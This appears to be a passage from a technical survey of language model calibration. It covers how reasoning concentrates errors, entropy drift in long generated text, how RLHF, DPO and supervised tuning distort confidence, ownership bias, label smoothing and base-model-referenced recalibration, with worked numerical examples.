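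Reasoning can make a post-trained model's wrong answers to a problem more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied post-trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the parameters. He drew eight samples per problem from each model on five sets of questions, then calculated for each problem the probability that two wrong answers would be the same. With the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this probability was 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51 with it.

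This probability rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also reduced the number of wrong answers, which changes the set of problems that enter the calculation. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both settings. One pairing had too few such problems to use, and the probability rose in the other nine. When these models reason and are wrong, their samples are more likely to agree on the wrong answer, so agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. He did not test base models, and he sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which by itself makes answers less varied than a temperature of 1 would.

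*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that take both images and text, reasoning improved the calibration of agreement among samples in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset where a comparison was possible. For one version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the ECE on a set of visual mathematics problems fell from 0.521 to 0.268. This is consistent with the results for base models, which had so little calibration error to begin with that reasoning could hardly reduce it.

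### Predicting a model's own answers

If the theory is right, a model that can easily predict its own answers should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original network stays unchanged. They used Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, each with all three response styles, which gave fifteen cases.

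For each question, they sampled 50 responses from the base model and reduced each one to its final answer. They then trained an adapter to produce these answers immediately from the question. In the reasoning style, the adapter had to give the answers that the model would have reached by reasoning, but without the reasoning. The training did not use the reference answers, so a wrong answer counted as a success if it was typical of the model.

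They kept 2,000 questions for testing and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model's distribution of answers to the adapter's probabilities. If the model answers 72 half the time and 70 the other half, an adapter that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of zero. An adapter that gives 72 a probability of 0.5, 70 a probability of 0.3, and other numbers the remaining 0.2 has a divergence of 0.26 nats.

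Models with a low divergence also had a low calibration error. Both were high in all five cases with reasoning and in one case without it, the smallest model answering in full sentences. That last case is informative because the theory without the probe would have predicted good calibration for it. The rest of the correlation is weaker evidence, because five of the fifteen cases involve reasoning and much of the pattern could come from any difference between reasoning and direct answers, including length. All fifteen cases come from one model family and one dataset.

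The probe suggests a way to check calibration before anyone has marked the answers, since it needs only questions and the model's own responses. Training it still requires 50 samples per question, and the paper doesn't claim to offer a practical method. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) has a related aim, which is to estimate uncertainty with less computation. It trains a small model to predict the spread of meanings from the question alone, which gives a measure of uncertainty in one pass without further sampling.

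### Where the theory might not hold

Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a likely exception, because the theory gives no guarantee for questions unlike the pretraining text. A model may repeat a common misconception in most of its samples and so be wrong with high confidence. But Kadavath and colleagues found their largest base models well calibrated on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Seeing the correct answer among the options may have helped.

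The requirement that questions resemble the pretraining text also makes the theory harder to refute. There is no agreed test of whether questions are similar enough to that text, so a researcher who found a badly calibrated base model could always blame the questions. The adapter probe is more useful for testing the theory because its measurement could contradict it.

The results cover only confidence estimated by sampling, and the four datasets contain only questions with one short answer, though the response may be a sentence or a page of reasoning. A request for a biography has no such answer. Two sampled biographies will rarely make exactly the same claims, so grouping whole responses by meaning would put almost every sample in its own group.

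## Measurements over long generated text

A page of generated text has no reference answer, but researchers can still check how unpredictable it is. If a model's probabilities are right, the text it generates should be, on average, as improbable under those probabilities as text written by people.

### Entropy and log loss

Let $P$ be the true distribution over texts and $Q$ the model's. The model's entropy and its log loss are both averages of $-\log Q(y)$, but the first is over text sampled from the model and the second is over real text:

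$$H(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[-\log Q(y)], \qquad L(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[-\log Q(y)].$$

If $Q = P$, the two averages are over the same distribution of texts, so both equal $H(P)$. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model entropy calibrated when $H(Q) = L(P,Q)$. An imperfect model can be overconfident, with entropy below its log loss, or underconfident, with entropy above it. In the earlier example, where a token has a true probability of 0.6 and there is one alternative, a model that gives the token 0.7 is overconfident, with an entropy of 0.611 nats and a log loss of 0.696. A model that gives it 0.55 is underconfident, with an entropy of 0.688 and a log loss of 0.678. Long text tends to be repetitive when the entropy is too low and incoherent when it is too high.

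Cao and colleagues derive this test from ordinary confidence calibration by scoring the model on log loss instead of on whether its top answer is right, and by averaging over all prompts instead of checking each level of confidence separately. Averaging makes the test more lenient, because too much entropy on some prompts can cancel too little on others.

### How a small error grows

Suppose real text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, and a model matches it exactly except for a one in a thousand chance of derailing at each token. From then on, it picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, which has an entropy of 10.8 nats per token. Real text never derails, so this flaw adds only about 0.001 nats per token to the log loss. In generated text, however, the chance of having derailed is about 10% by token 100 and 50% by token 700, which raises the average entropy at those positions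 to about 3.7 and 6.9 nats.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, use a model of this kind to show that their worst-case bound can't be improved in general. If the divergence from real text is at most $\varepsilon$ nats per token, the text is $T$ tokens long and the vocabulary has $M$ tokens, the gap between entropy and log loss per token is at most

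$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\Bigl(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\Bigr).$$

The bound applies to the model mixed with a little of the uniform distribution, so that no text has a probability near zero. With 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, a divergence of 0.00001 nats per token still allows a gap of 1.5 nats. At a divergence of 0.001, the bound is about 15 nats, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible entropy. A low log loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's long outputs resemble real text.

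### The drift in older models

Braverman and colleagues then measured the gap in four language models. They started each model from a piece of real text, let it generate, and averaged the entropy of the next-word distribution at each position over more than 500 runs. They used position 700 to represent the long run.

The table gives their results as perplexities. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the entropy or log loss in nats, and is roughly the number of plausible choices for the next word. The last column converts the difference back into nats.

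| Model | Training text | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity of generated text | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

The first two models are recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had the lowest perplexity on real text and the largest gap. OpenAI hadn't released its validation data, so the researchers used several *New York Times* articles and found a log loss comparable to the published one. The models differ in their training text and vocabulary, so we can't tell from the table which design drifts least.

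### A correction with one parameter

The same paper gives a correction that removes the gap in theory. It raises the probability of every whole text to the same power and rescales:

$$Q_\alpha(y) = \frac{Q(y)^{1+\alpha}}{Z_\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \text{ chosen to minimise } L(P, Q_\alpha).$$

At the best $\alpha$, the slope of the log loss is zero. That slope is the average of $-\log Q(y)$ over real text minus its average over text from $Q_\alpha$, so the two averages must be equal. The corrected model's entropy therefore equals its log loss. Its log loss is no higher than the original model's, since $\alpha = 0$ was one of the choices, and it is strictly lower if the original model's entropy and log loss differed.

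This correction differs from lowering the temperature at each token because it takes probability away from tokens after which the rest of the text is very uncertain. Suppose a text starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A there is only one possible continuation, and after B there are 100 equally likely ones. Lowering the temperature at each token changes nothing, because every choice is between equally likely options. Raising the probability of each whole text to the power 1.1 and renormalizing increases the probability of starting with A from 0.5 to 0.61, because each text that starts with B is individually improbable.

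Computing $Z_\alpha$ exactly requires a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible for long texts. Braverman and colleagues therefore tried a version that looks only one token ahead and adjusts each candidate by the entropy of the step after it. On a recurrent network trained on the Penn Treebank, this cut the perplexity of long generated text by almost 20 points, roughly half of the gap in the table. This version still requires running the model once for every candidate token. Braverman and colleagues also print samples from a corrected Transformer, which are shorter and more coherent than the originals. But they chose openings on which the original model ran unusually long, so some shortening was likely even without the correction.

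### Larger models drift almost as much

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 19 base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories from an online writing forum and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each. For each example, the model was given 128 tokens of human text, preceded by the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and generated up to 1,024 tokens.

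The log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising above it. On Wikipedia passages and stories, the entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, but on code it rose more slowly in the larger models.

To summarise the effect of size, they fitted a power law to each family, with calibration error proportional to model size raised to some exponent. The percentages below follow from the exponents.

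| Model families | Exponent, prose | Change in error with a model ten times larger | Exponent, code | Change in error with a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | none | about −0.2 | 37% lower |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | 26% lower | about −0.35 | 55% lower |

Even in the newer families, cutting the error on prose to a tenth would take a model tens of millions of times larger, if the trend held that far. Cao and colleagues speculate that newer models improve faster with size because developers now finish pretraining on better and less varied text. Most developers don't publish enough detail to check this.

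They attribute the slow improvement to the very long tail of rare items in language. In their simplified setting, a model only counts the tokens in its training data. It generates normally until it produces a token that appeared there exactly once, and then it derails. Average entropy rises roughly linearly with length, at a rate proportional to the chance of producing such a token. More training data adds examples of the old rare tokens, but it also introduces new ones.

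If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{a}$, the chance of producing a token seen once falls with the number of training tokens $m$ as $m^{1/a - 1}$. The measured $a$ was 1.5 for code and 1.114 for the stories, which predicts exponents of −0.33 and −0.10. Both predictions are close to the exponents measured for the newer families.

The match is suggestive, but it rests on only three datasets. The formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires $a$ above 1, so it doesn't strictly apply to Wikipedia, where $a$ was 0.918. The theory also concerns the amount of training data, while the experiment varied the size of the model. All the Pythia models trained on the same text, so the theory can't explain why the larger ones would drift less on code.

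### What truncated sampling buys and costs

Most readers never see this drift, because developers rarely sample from a model's unaltered probabilities. They lower the temperature or sample only from the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold. These changes reduce or eliminate the chance that a rare token will derail the text.

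Lowering the temperature raises the log loss on real text, which Cao and colleagues use as their measure of lost diversity. Suppose three tokens have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model predicts them exactly. A temperature of 0.8 changes them to about 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07. The entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.818 nats, and the log loss rises from 0.898 to 0.907. Strict truncation does worse by this measure, because the log loss is infinite if a person ever uses a token that the rule has removed.

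Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8, and each reduction lowered the entropy and raised the log loss. The temperature that closed the gap between the two was similar for models of different sizes, which may be why people truncate large models about as heavily as small ones. Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss in most of the models, and it left the largest ones with too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception in that tuning seemed to increase its calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect an unresolved problem with its tokenizer configuration, because other people have also had trouble with these models.

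Too much truncation is also harmful. In samples from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the lowest-entropy passages were repetitive or copied from the training data, and the highest-entropy passages, at around 5 nats per token or more, were gibberish.

### Correcting the drift without the cost

Temperature and truncation reduce entropy at the expense of log loss, but the power correction shows that this trade-off isn't inevitable. Cao and colleagues asked whether a procedure that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time could avoid it too. Theirs adjusts each candidate token by the total entropy of everything that might follow it:

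$$\tilde Q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl\{(1+\alpha_t)\log Q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \alpha_t\, \hat f(y_{\le t})\bigr\}.$$

Here $\hat f$ is a trained predictor of that future entropy. The procedure starts at the last position, chooses the $\alpha_t$ that minimises log loss there, trains predictors of the entropy that remains, and works backwards to the first position. If every predictor is within $\delta$ nats on average and the slope of the loss at each chosen $\alpha_t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the total gap between entropy and log loss is at most

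$$2T\delta + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\alpha_t)\,\varepsilon,$$

and the log loss is no higher than the original model's.

The theorem assumes that some efficient method can train such predictors to any accuracy. Cao and colleagues think this is plausible for neural networks but haven't tested it, and the assumption is demanding. At 3 nats per token, the future entropy near the start of a 1,000-token text is about 3,000 nats, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 nats per token would require predicting it to within 0.05. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token, which comes to 50 million for a text of this length and a vocabulary of 50,000. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and present it as evidence that the trade-off is avoidable in principle.

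A more practical attempt is EPIC, a sampling method from *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026). It looks a limited number of tokens ahead and fits a single $\alpha$ on held-out text or on a larger model's output. To pick a token, it adds random noise and the entropy correction to each candidate's log-probability, then chooses the candidate with the highest total. Because the correction has known bounds, EPIC can rule out most candidates and compute the future entropy of only a few. Ahmed and Singh report that a language model acting as judge preferred EPIC's stories and summaries to those from the usual sampling methods, and that EPIC did better than all of those methods on mathematical problems.

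They also prove that the best $\alpha$ makes the average lookahead entropy equal to its value on real text without raising the log loss. But the averages are over openings taken from real text, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model continuing its own output, which is where the drift occurs.

### Passing one test and failing the other

These results are consistent with the good calibration of base models on short answers, because the two tests cover different events. The short-answer test measures how often the model's most probable answer is right, while the long-text test measures whether whole passages are as unpredictable as human writing, counting every choice of wording. The derailing model from earlier in this section would do well on the short-answer test, since it has only a 0.5% chance of derailing within a five-token answer, but it would fail the long-text test badly over 1,000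 tokens.

A model can also pass the entropy test without being calibrated. If it gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each on every question, its entropy and log loss are both 0.693 nats whatever the right answers are, so it passes even if "yes" is right 90% of the time. The test doesn't measure factual accuracy either. One of the Qwen2.5 samples with moderate entropy describes a television show that debuted on August 13 and had a showcase "the following evening on August 19".

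The drift complicates the idea that pretraining makes every easy correction. Wherever entropy and log loss differ, raising the model's probabilities for whole texts to some power and renormalizing would lower the loss, so pretraining has missed a correction with a single parameter. To apply this correction one token at a time, though, a model would have to predict the entropy of everything it might go on to write. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of semantic calibration, in which a model learns only corrections that depend on things it can already predict about its own output.

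They also found that base models were underconfident after written-out reasoning, and that their sampled answers were scattered over many wrong ones. Excess entropy in long text is also underconfidence, so the same accumulation of small errors may cause both results. However, the entropy studies didn't measure whether answers were right.

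## Comparisons before and after post-training

The public mostly uses post-trained models, so it matters how much of a base model's calibration remains after post-training. The best-known comparison comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 as a base model and 0.074 after post-training. The confidences were the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D, and OpenAI's chart pools all four options, which tends to give a lower ECE than the top answer alone would.

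The base and post-trained models were equally accurate, on average, on the multiple-choice questions of the exams OpenAI tried, so lost knowledge is an unlikely cause of the higher ECE. It's hard to learn much more from this comparison because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, how it constructed the training data, the details of the training or which MMLU questions it used. It did name its method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's preferences between replies.

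### Six open models

Developers of open models release both the base and post-trained versions, so the two can be compared more closely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the post-trained versions of the six base models in the earlier MMLU table. They ran each one twice, once with the plain prompt they had used for the base model and once with its chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's.

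With the plain prompt, the post-trained models were 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the base models, but their average ECE was roughly three times as high, at 0.193 compared with 0.062. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and raised average ECE to 0.220. The average Brier score also got worse, from 0.153 to 0.232, even though the models answered more questions correctly.

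| Model | Rise in ECE over base, plain prompt | ECE with chat template | Error rate with chat template | ECE divided by error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.051 | 0.167 | 30.9% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.022 | 0.109 | 20.7% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.197 | 0.242 | 27.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.074 | 0.137 | 16.8% | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.322 | 0.421 | 41.9% | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.120 | 0.245 | 25.5% | 0.96 |

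The last column divides ECE by error rate, which helps in comparing models of different accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, so a value near 1 means that the model was almost certain of nearly everything. The value can go slightly above 1 if a few right answers had low confidence. The larger model in each family has the lower ECE, but mostly because it makes fewer mistakes. The differences between families are much bigger, with the two Llama models at about half the ECE that complete certainty would produce and the two Gemma models at nearly all of it. This suggests that the developer's training recipe matters more than size, though two models per family are too few to establish it.

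The paper describes these ECEs as pooled over all four options, but some of them are too high to be pooled figures. If a model put all its probability on one option and was right 58% of the time, its pooled ECE would be about 0.21, half the value for the smaller Gemma. The figures probably cover only the top answer. If so, the base models' ECEs do too, and they don't need to be doubled as pooled figures would. With only about 285 questions, the rise of 0.022 for the larger Llama could be chance, but most of the other rises are too large for chance to explain.

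Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models about their confidence in each of the four options in turn, using P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The post-trained version had a higher ECE than the base version for every model and every method, with or without the chat template.

### What a reward does to probabilities

Pretraining penalises a model whenever its probabilities differ from the frequencies in its text. Reinforcement learning has no such penalty unless the reward includes a scoring rule for confidence. Suppose a question has two answers, a calibrated base model assigns the first a probability of 0.7, and training rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. The expected reward is highest if the trained model always gives the first answer, so training pushes that answer's probability towards 1, as the absolute-difference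 penalty did in the section on cross-entropy.

Developers usually restrain this by penalising divergence from the model they started with. Let $p(y)$ be that model's probability for the response $y$, $r(y)$ the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Training then looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

To find the maximum, define

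$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If we solve this for $r(y)$ and substitute the result, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $q = q^*$. The best distribution therefore gives each $y$ its starting probability times the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

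On a new question, the model has no access to the grader's decision. If its only information is the base model's calibrated probabilities, the expected rewards are 0.7 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second. The formula then multiplies the odds of 7 to 3 by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. With $\beta$ = ⅓, the probability of the first answer rises from 0.7 to 0.89, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time. Returning the probability to 0.7 would lower the cross-entropy by 0.12 nats per question. Pretraining would probably have made such a large correction, but the reward objective provides no incentive for it.

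The sharpening is an exact power if the reward rises in proportion to the base model's log-probability. When $r(y) = c\log p(y)$, $q^*(y)$ is proportional to $p(y)^{1+c/\beta}$. With $c/\beta = 1.5$, the exponent is 2.5. Raising probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to that power gives 0.410 and 0.049, which rescale to 0.89 and 0.11.

Rewards sharpen the distribution when they tend to favour answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. We would expect this if the base model is informative and the graders reward correct answers. A reward that is the same for every response leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one that favours answers with low probability under the base model makes the distribution flatter.

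Preference training can distort probabilities too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies labelled with the preferred one, and aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Its log loss scores predictions of which reply the judge prefers, not which answer is right. Suppose judges prefer the first of two answers 60% of the time. The optimum multiplies the odds between them by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is about 58 when $\beta$ = 0.1. This fairly weak preference therefore raises a starting probability of 0.7 to 0.99.

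Flaws in the reward could add to this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct. They also cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who blame "preference collapse", in which optimising for people's preferences concentrates probability on one answer and neglects others that may be correct.

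### A temperature of 2.5

If post-training raises probabilities to the power 2.5, then dividing the log-probabilities by 2.5 and renormalizing restores the originals. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried this correction, known as setting the temperature to 2.5, on models trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models started from the base models used in the rest of the study and looked very miscalibrated. The same temperature largely fixed the problem on three separate evaluations, so training had changed the probabilities in roughly the same way on each.

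A single temperature undoes most of the effect of the right-or-wrong reward from the example above, even though that reward doesn't sharpen probabilities by an exact power. The table continues that example, with two possible answers and $\beta$ = ⅓.

| Base probability, and chance of being right | After training on the reward | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
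| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.95 |

The repair is nearly exact in the middle of the range but leaves some underconfidence at the top. Real training involves many kinds of prompt and an imperfect reward, so the example makes the 2022 result less surprising but doesn't establish that it happened this way.

As further evidence of sharpening, Kadavath and colleagues note that in earlier tests of gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair. Changing the temperature can only stretch or compress a model's probabilities. If training has pushed the model's confidence in both right and wrong answers to almost exactly 1, the information needed to tell them apart may be lost.

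### One model at three stages

A comparison must include the intermediate versions of a model to show which stage of post-training harmed its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised instruction tuning, and a version with the same tuning followed by DPO. They measured semantic calibration, as in their tests of base models. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

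Their theory predicts this. Supervised tuning minimises cross-entropy, as pretraining does, so the link between calibration and local loss optimality still applies to the data the model trains on. The link does not apply to DPO or reinforcement learning. However, DPO also uses different data and comes last, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. An experiment could isolate it by training two copies of the tuned model on the same replies, one with DPO and one with further cross-entropy training on the preferred replies.

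The same paper also tested post-trained models from several families, with less uniform results. Many were miscalibrated, usually by overconfidence. But when the models wrote out their reasoning, they were underconfident on the primary-school word problems of GSM8K and overconfident on the competition-style problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. The underconfidence on GSM8K may have the same cause as in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training, but they don't claim that post-training always ruins it.

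Among the overconfident models, they found little relation between accuracy and calibration error, except that calibration error cannot exceed the error rate. A more accurate assistant can therefore have a lower calibration error without being any better at recognising its mistakes.

### The disagreement over supervised tuning

Other researchers find that supervised tuning harms calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) compared open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU and found the tuned versions visibly overconfident, whichever dataset the developer had used. They also tuned models themselves on Tulu3, a public collection, and report that common tuning methods significantly worsen calibration. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues named instruction tuning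 and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration.

These findings contradict the Mistral result less than they seem to. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the supervised version was better calibrated than the DPO version, but supervised tuning may still have done some harm. The measures also differ, since one study counted sampled answers by meaning and the other used the probabilities of letters. The six-model study can't settle the matter because it calls the treatment "instruction tuning" but tested versions that had been through their developers' whole post-training process.

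Narrow data is the explanation that requires the fewest new assumptions. Cross-entropy encourages calibration on the text a model trains on, and in supervised tuning the loss covers only the replies in a fairly small collection of examples, which may include few or no exam questions with lettered options. If developers also train on the collection several times, the model can begin to memorise it, much as the small image classifiers did.

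Training on synthetic replies can make a model overconfident even when it fits them perfectly. Suppose the model that writes the replies gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and across many such questions these answers are correct 70% and 30% of the time. If the developer always keeps the most probable answer, a student model trained on these replies minimises its loss by giving that answer a probability of 1. This is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the training text, where no other answer appears, but it is 30 percentage points too high as confidence that the answer is correct.

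*Towards Objective Fine-tuning: How LLMs' Prior Knowledge Causes Potential Poor Calibration?* (2025) links poor calibration to facts the model already knows and proposes a correction applied during training. The selection of tuning examples could explain this link. If the base model would answer most of them correctly, its preferred answer is nearly always right on that set, so higher confidence lowers the loss. The model would then be overconfident if it stayed nearly certain on questions it gets right only 70% of the time.

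Huang, Lu and Zeng propose a third cause, a loss of variety in the model's internal features. They use a theorem from a 2024 paper by Oh and colleagues, which bounds the error on unfamiliar data by a sum that includes

$$\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. The more the features duplicate one another, the smaller $\sigma_{\min}$ becomes and the weaker the guarantee. They cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning reduces the variety of features.

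This is suggestive at best, because a weaker upper bound doesn't mean that the error has grown. The bound also seems too loose to be informative about a real model. If each feature is scaled to have a variance of 1, $\sigma_{\min}$ can't exceed 1, so the term is at least $d$, which is in the thousands for a language model, while the squared distance between two sets of probabilities never exceeds 2.

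Narrow data and prior knowledge are the more convincing explanations, and both could be true. To help assess them, researchers could tune copies of one base model on equal amounts of known and unknown material, with a single pass over each, and then test the copies on MMLU and on questions of the same kind as the training examples.

### Fair calibration after post-training

Some post-trained models are reasonably well calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured the probability GPT-4 gave to its chosen option on practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time when it gave its answers a similar probability.

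The chart labels the model only as GPT-4, which presumably means the released, post-trained version. If it was the base model, the result isn't evidence about post-training. A gap of 3 points is consistent with the overall ECE of 0.074 that OpenAI reported on MMLU, and if 93% of the answers given 0.96 are right, those answers are overconfident by at most 3 points. GPT-3.5's gap was 41 points, so two post-trained models from one company can differ widely. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models may also have differed in their post-training.

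### Changing who gave the answer

Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed a proposed answer to a question in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked each model how likely the answer was to be right. This is possible because the chat template marks which text is the model's own.

| Way of asking, MMLU | Average confidence when the answer is in the assistant's turn, compared with the user's | ECE, same comparison |
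|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points higher | 0.098 higher |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points higher | 0.179 higher |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 points higher | 0.261 higher |

The same pattern appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, and MMLU questions without options, and in GPT-5.2, a proprietary model. On MMLU, the confidences for the four options of a question should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% in the user's turn.

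The researchers call this "ownership bias" and recommend putting the answer in the user's turn before asking about it, which needs no retraining. For P(True), the average ECE was 0.096 in the base models and 0.288 in the post-trained ones with the chat template, so a reduction of 0.098 closes about half the gap. Ownership may not be the only cause, though. In the stated-percentage test, the prompt said "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" otherwise. The test also went through all four options, so most of the answers in the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have chosen.

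### Label smoothing

Developers can also act during supervised tuning. Ordinary cross-entropy treats the token in the training text as having a probability of 1 and every other token as having 0. Label smoothing takes a small share $s$ of that probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ possible tokens. If the true probability of a token is $p$, the loss is now lowest when the model reports

$$q = (1-s)\,p + \frac{s}{K}.$$

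So label smoothing makes the loss improper in order to discourage near-certain predictions. With four possible outcomes and $s$ = 0.1, a model minimizes the loss by predicting 0.655 for an outcome whose true probability is 0.7. But a language model has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so smoothing lowers the probabilities of A, B, C and D by almost the same proportion, and their relative shares hardly change. Any benefit on multiple-choice questions therefore probably comes from preventing predictions on the training examples from becoming ever more extreme.

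Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on Tulu3 with and without smoothing. On MMLU, smoothing reduced several measures of calibration error and barely affected accuracy. It worked well for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but much less well for the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probabilities as tightly, which leaves less overconfidence for smoothing to prevent. That may hold for their Llama models, but the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in the six-model study was almost certain of everything, so small models can evidently still be overconfident after full post-training.

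### The base model as a reference

Temperature scaling normally requires questions with known answers. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) lets the temperature vary instead of using one value throughout. Other methods need no known answers because they use the base model's confidence as the target. Suppose the post-trained model gives its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions a confidence of 0.95, and the base model gives the same answers 0.75. A temperature of about 2.7 lowers the post-trained model's confidence to 0.75.

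The two models sometimes give different answers, which complicates the matching. If the post-trained model has switched from a wrong answer to the right one, the base model's probability for the new answer will be too low, and copying it would produce underconfidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) introduced a method called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment to address this problem. Two papers from January 2026 use the same general idea. *BaseCal* uses signals from the base model and needs no labelled answers, and *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* corrects the confidence afterwards without changing the model's parameters.

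Even if the post-trained model's confidence matched the base model's perfectly, it would still include the base model's own errors. In the six-model study, post-training with the chat template raised accuracy by 4.8 points on average, so confidence copied from a calibrated base model would be about that much too low. That error is small compared with the alternative, an ECE of 0.22. The method would work much less well on tests where base models are badly calibrated, as two of three were on MMLU-ProX. It also requires access to the base model, which the developers of most proprietary assistants don't release.

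## The proof that calibrated models make factual errors

Imitating real text closely can conflict with stating only true facts. For example, obituaries give the birthdays of people whom no other document mentions. A model that writes about such people as often as real text does will sometimes write about people it has no information on, and it will have to guess their birthdays. Two papers formalize this observation by proving a minimum rate of false statements that depends on the training data and on a particular kind of calibration.

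### Facts without a pattern

Some facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, follow a rule that a model can learn from examples. Others have no such rule. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, and knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help predict it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) calls these facts arbitrary. Another of its examples is a post about what someone ate for lunch, where and why.

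A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often new text will state an arbitrary fact that is missing from the training data. The estimate is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. If we remove one example at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its fact is new to the remaining examples only if it appeared once in the full set.

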